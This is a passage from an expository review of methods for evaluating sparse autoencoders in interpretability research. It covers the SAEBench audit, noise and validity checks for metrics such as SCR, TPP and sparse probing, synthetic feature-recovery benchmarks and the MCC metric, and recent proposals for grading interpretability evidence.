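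McCann proposes a stricter test but did not run it. The evaluator pairs each latent with others that fire on similar text, then collects passages on which only one latent in the pair fires. A judge who has read the first latent's label should be able to tell which passages activate it. If the label fits both latents equally well, the judge can only guess. Another proposal, which takes less work, divides each score by the number of latents with the same label, but a labelling model could avoid the penalty by rewording the label, for example as "nouns in the plural".

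The collection probably exaggerates how common the problem is. It was not a random sample, and 13 of its 15 most common labels concern singular and plural forms. It also combines two language models and many layers, so several latents for plural nouns are to be expected. The count of 722 latents is slightly wrong too, since the 470 from one model and 277 from the other come to 746 after removing the one duplicate. None of this affects the basic objection that a three-word label is a poor name for one latent among 100,000.

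### The audit of SAEBench

In May 2026, Chanin, who had helped write SAEBench, audited it. In Chanin's view, a good metric should give the same SAE the same score each time, show improvement as an SAE trains, distinguish better SAEs from worse ones, and track true quality where it is known. It should also rank SAEs consistently when a setting that shouldn't matter is changed.

The simplest check was to run each test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE with different random seeds. The SAE never changed, so any difference between the scores was noise. If the five scores have a standard deviation of $s$, then two SAEs tested once each have to differ by about

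$$2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

before one can be 95% confident that the difference is real. The factor 2.78 is higher than the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$.

For the spurious correlation test (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP), a researcher must also choose how many latents to switch off, and the standard number is 10. At that setting, the average TPP score was 0.025, and two SAEs would have to differ by 0.039, more than the average score itself, to be told apart. After publication, SAEBench added sae-probes, a version of sparse probing that uses the 113 datasets collected by Kantamneni and colleagues instead of the original five. On sae-probes, a difference of 0.008 was enough, on a score of 0.80.

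Chanin next followed SAEs through training, including four that differed a lot, with two designs (BatchTopK and Matryoshka) and two levels of sparsity. Most scores for these four rose during training, but SCR and TPP fell when the tests switched off 500 latents, as if training had made the SAEs worse. SCR also fell at its standard setting for both BatchTopK SAEs.

The other group was four variants of the Matryoshka design that differed only in how many nested dictionaries each training step used. Researchers often have to choose between variants this similar. Chanin trained each variant from three random starts and split the variation in every score into the parts due to the variant, the random start and the point in training. The variant accounted for more than a fifth of the variation in only 7 of the 34 scores. Pure noise would produce a share that large less than once in 1,000 tries.

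Even seven is a generous count, because three of these scores measure reconstruction error in slightly different ways and a fourth is the share of latents that are alive. The other three are sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five latents, and one of RAVEL's three scores. For nine of the 34, including SCR and TPP at their standard settings, a different variant won with each random start. Four equally good variants would produce this result 38% of the time by chance, as Chanin notes, so it illustrates the problem but adds little evidence.

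Another possible explanation for the weak results is that the four variants are almost equally good, in which case a metric that fails to separate them is not at fault. Nobody can check this on a language model. The metrics agreed moderately on how to rank the four very different SAEs, with an average rank correlation of 0.44, but almost not at all on the four similar ones, where the average was 0.08.

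### Known features again

Testing whether a metric measures quality requires SAEs whose quality is known, so researchers returned to artificial data. Korznikov and colleagues used 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active at a time. This was a much harder problem than Conjecture's in 2022, which had two features per dimension instead of 32. They gave each SAE the right number of latents and the right L0.

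When all features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about two thirds of the variance. Only three true features had a similarity above 0.8 with any direction BatchTopK learned. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because its fixed number of active latents leaves less room for alternative solutions.

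The group also tried a more realistic version in which some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them the most common ones. The most common 9% of features account for nearly 60% of all activations here, so an SAE can reconstruct most of the data without learning the others. This is stronger evidence against relying on reconstruction than the frozen SAEs provide, because the true features are known.

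These features were independent of one another, unlike features in language. *SynthSAEBench*, which Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso released in February 2026, adds correlations and a hierarchy. Its standard model has 16,384 features. Of these, 10,880 form 128 family trees, in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, and siblings are never active together. In the same way, "short" can be active only if "starts with S" is, so the data contains the conditions that lead to absorption. The benchmark is meant as a minimum requirement, because a design that fails when the features are known to be directions is unlikely to work on a language model, where they may not be. Passing is much weaker evidence that a design will work on a language model.

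For the audit, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data, using five designs at seven sparsity levels. Each SAE had 4,096 latents, so none could learn every feature, and Chanin assumed that they would learn roughly the 4,096 most common ones.

The main measure of recovery is a stricter relative of the MMCS from 2022. It pairs each learned direction $d_i$ with a different true feature $t_{\pi(i)}$, chooses the pairing $\pi$ with the highest total similarity, and takes the average:

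$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{m}\,\max_{\pi}\,\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\cos\!\left(t_{\pi(i)},\, d_i\right)\right| .$$

MCC stands for mean correlation coefficient. Suppose the true features are $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, and an SAE has learned $(0, 1)$ and a direction between the two features, $(0.8, 0.6)$. The closest match for both features is $(0.8, 0.6)$, with similarities of 0.8 and 0.96, so the MMCS is 0.88. MCC matches each latent to at most one feature, and the best pairing gives similarities of 0.8 and 0.8, for an average of 0.80. This means an SAE doesn't get double credit for a latent that merges two features. Duplicate latents also lower the score, which fixes the weakness that Conjecture had listed. A second measure checks whether each latent fires at the same times as its feature.

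Chanin then built artificial versions of three tests and compared their rankings of the 35 SAEs with the true ones. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. The table combines this with the earlier checks:

| Test | Score of one SAE | Smallest reliable difference | During training | Correlation with MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 | Rises | 0.65 to 0.76 (general probing test) |
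| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 | Rises | 0.48 to 0.70 |
| RAVEL, best of its scores | 0.706 | 0.004 | Rises | Needs real language |
| Autointerpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 | Rises | Needs real language |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 | Falls for two of four SAEs | 0.65 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.025 | 0.039 | Rises | −0.03 |

The probing correlations cover features the SAEs were expected to learn and combinations that include those features. For sae-probes, the table uses the closest artificial test, with four latents.

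TPP had no relationship with recovery at its standard setting. SCR ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones, although its result in the table looks acceptable. When the test switched off 500 latents, SCR's correlation with recovery was −0.64, so SAEs with better recovery tended to score lower. On three variations of the artificial data, SCR's correlation at the standard setting ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, though each correlation was calculated from only five trained SAEs.

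Chanin advises researchers not to use SCR or TPP at all, and found sae-probes the most reliable of the tests. But probing can't always show which SAE is best. With 16 latents, almost every SAE identified single features with over 99% accuracy, even though their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

The results of all three artificial tests also depend on a benchmark that Chanin co-wrote, and other artificial data might favour other metrics or designs. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (Xiao and Wilson, 2026) gives an example. A model's output layer amplifies some directions more than others, in their experiment by up to 100 times. Undoing this amplification before training the SAE raised recovery from 0.50 to 0.84 when they had created the features before the amplification, but lowered it from 0.84 to 0.48 when they had created them after it. Whether the correction helped therefore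 depended on how they had made the data, and nobody knows which of the two ways matches a language model.

### What now counts as evidence

By October 2026, researchers still had not agreed on a score for SAEs. In their survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues argue that researchers have been making four different claims and often using evidence for one to support another, although none guarantees the others. The claims are that an SAE recovers the true features, that its latents have accurate descriptions, that those descriptions explain how the model computes its answers, and that the latents are useful for some task.

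The survey grades the evidence for each claim separately. A description based on a few chosen examples has weak support. It has moderate support if it predicts when the latent fires on unseen text, which is roughly what autointerpretability scores measure. Stronger support requires testing the description against difficult counterexamples and checking that it doesn't fit similar latents equally well, as McCann also demands.

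Claims about how a model works need more evidence. An edit to a latent should leave the SAE's reconstruction error in place, so that the effect comes only from the edit. The survey's formula for this is essentially the one Cunningham and colleagues used in 2023 to swap names. But a successful edit can still mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a direction with two parts. One part follows a concept but has no effect on the output, and the other can affect the output but is normally inactive. Changing the activation along this direction changes the answer through a route the model does not normally use.

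Zhang and Wang (2026) argue in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that the field lacks a definition of a good dictionary. They propose that latents should serve as atomic units of explanation, and derive five requirements from this. Each latent should stand for one concept, no two latents should stand for the same concept, and every concept should have a latent. No latent should be dead, and only a few should be active on any input.

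They also object to averaging over latents as if all of them mattered equally. If latent $i$ has activation $f_i(x)$ on input $x$, its share of the total is

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}.$$

In the SAEs Zhang and Wang tested, the ten most frequently active latents typically accounted for 7.8% of the total activation, and in some cases over 30%. If only those ten were unclear in an SAE with 10,000 latents, 99.9% of its latents would be clear, but the unclear ones could make up almost a third of a typical explanation. A plain average across latents would give those ten almost no weight. Zhang and Wang report that, across hundreds of SAEs, the latents with the largest shares of activation were less interpretable than the rest and more likely to duplicate one another. DeepMind researchers had noticed in 2024 that very frequent latents tended to be harder to interpret.

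The requirement of one latent per concept assumes a list of concepts at a chosen level of detail. Leask's group had found that SAEs do not supply such a list, since "Einstein" can be a single unit or three. Zhang and Wang accept that researchers have to choose the level. They can check the requirement directly with artificial data, but for a language model they still have to rely on another model's descriptions of the latents, now weighted towards the most active ones.
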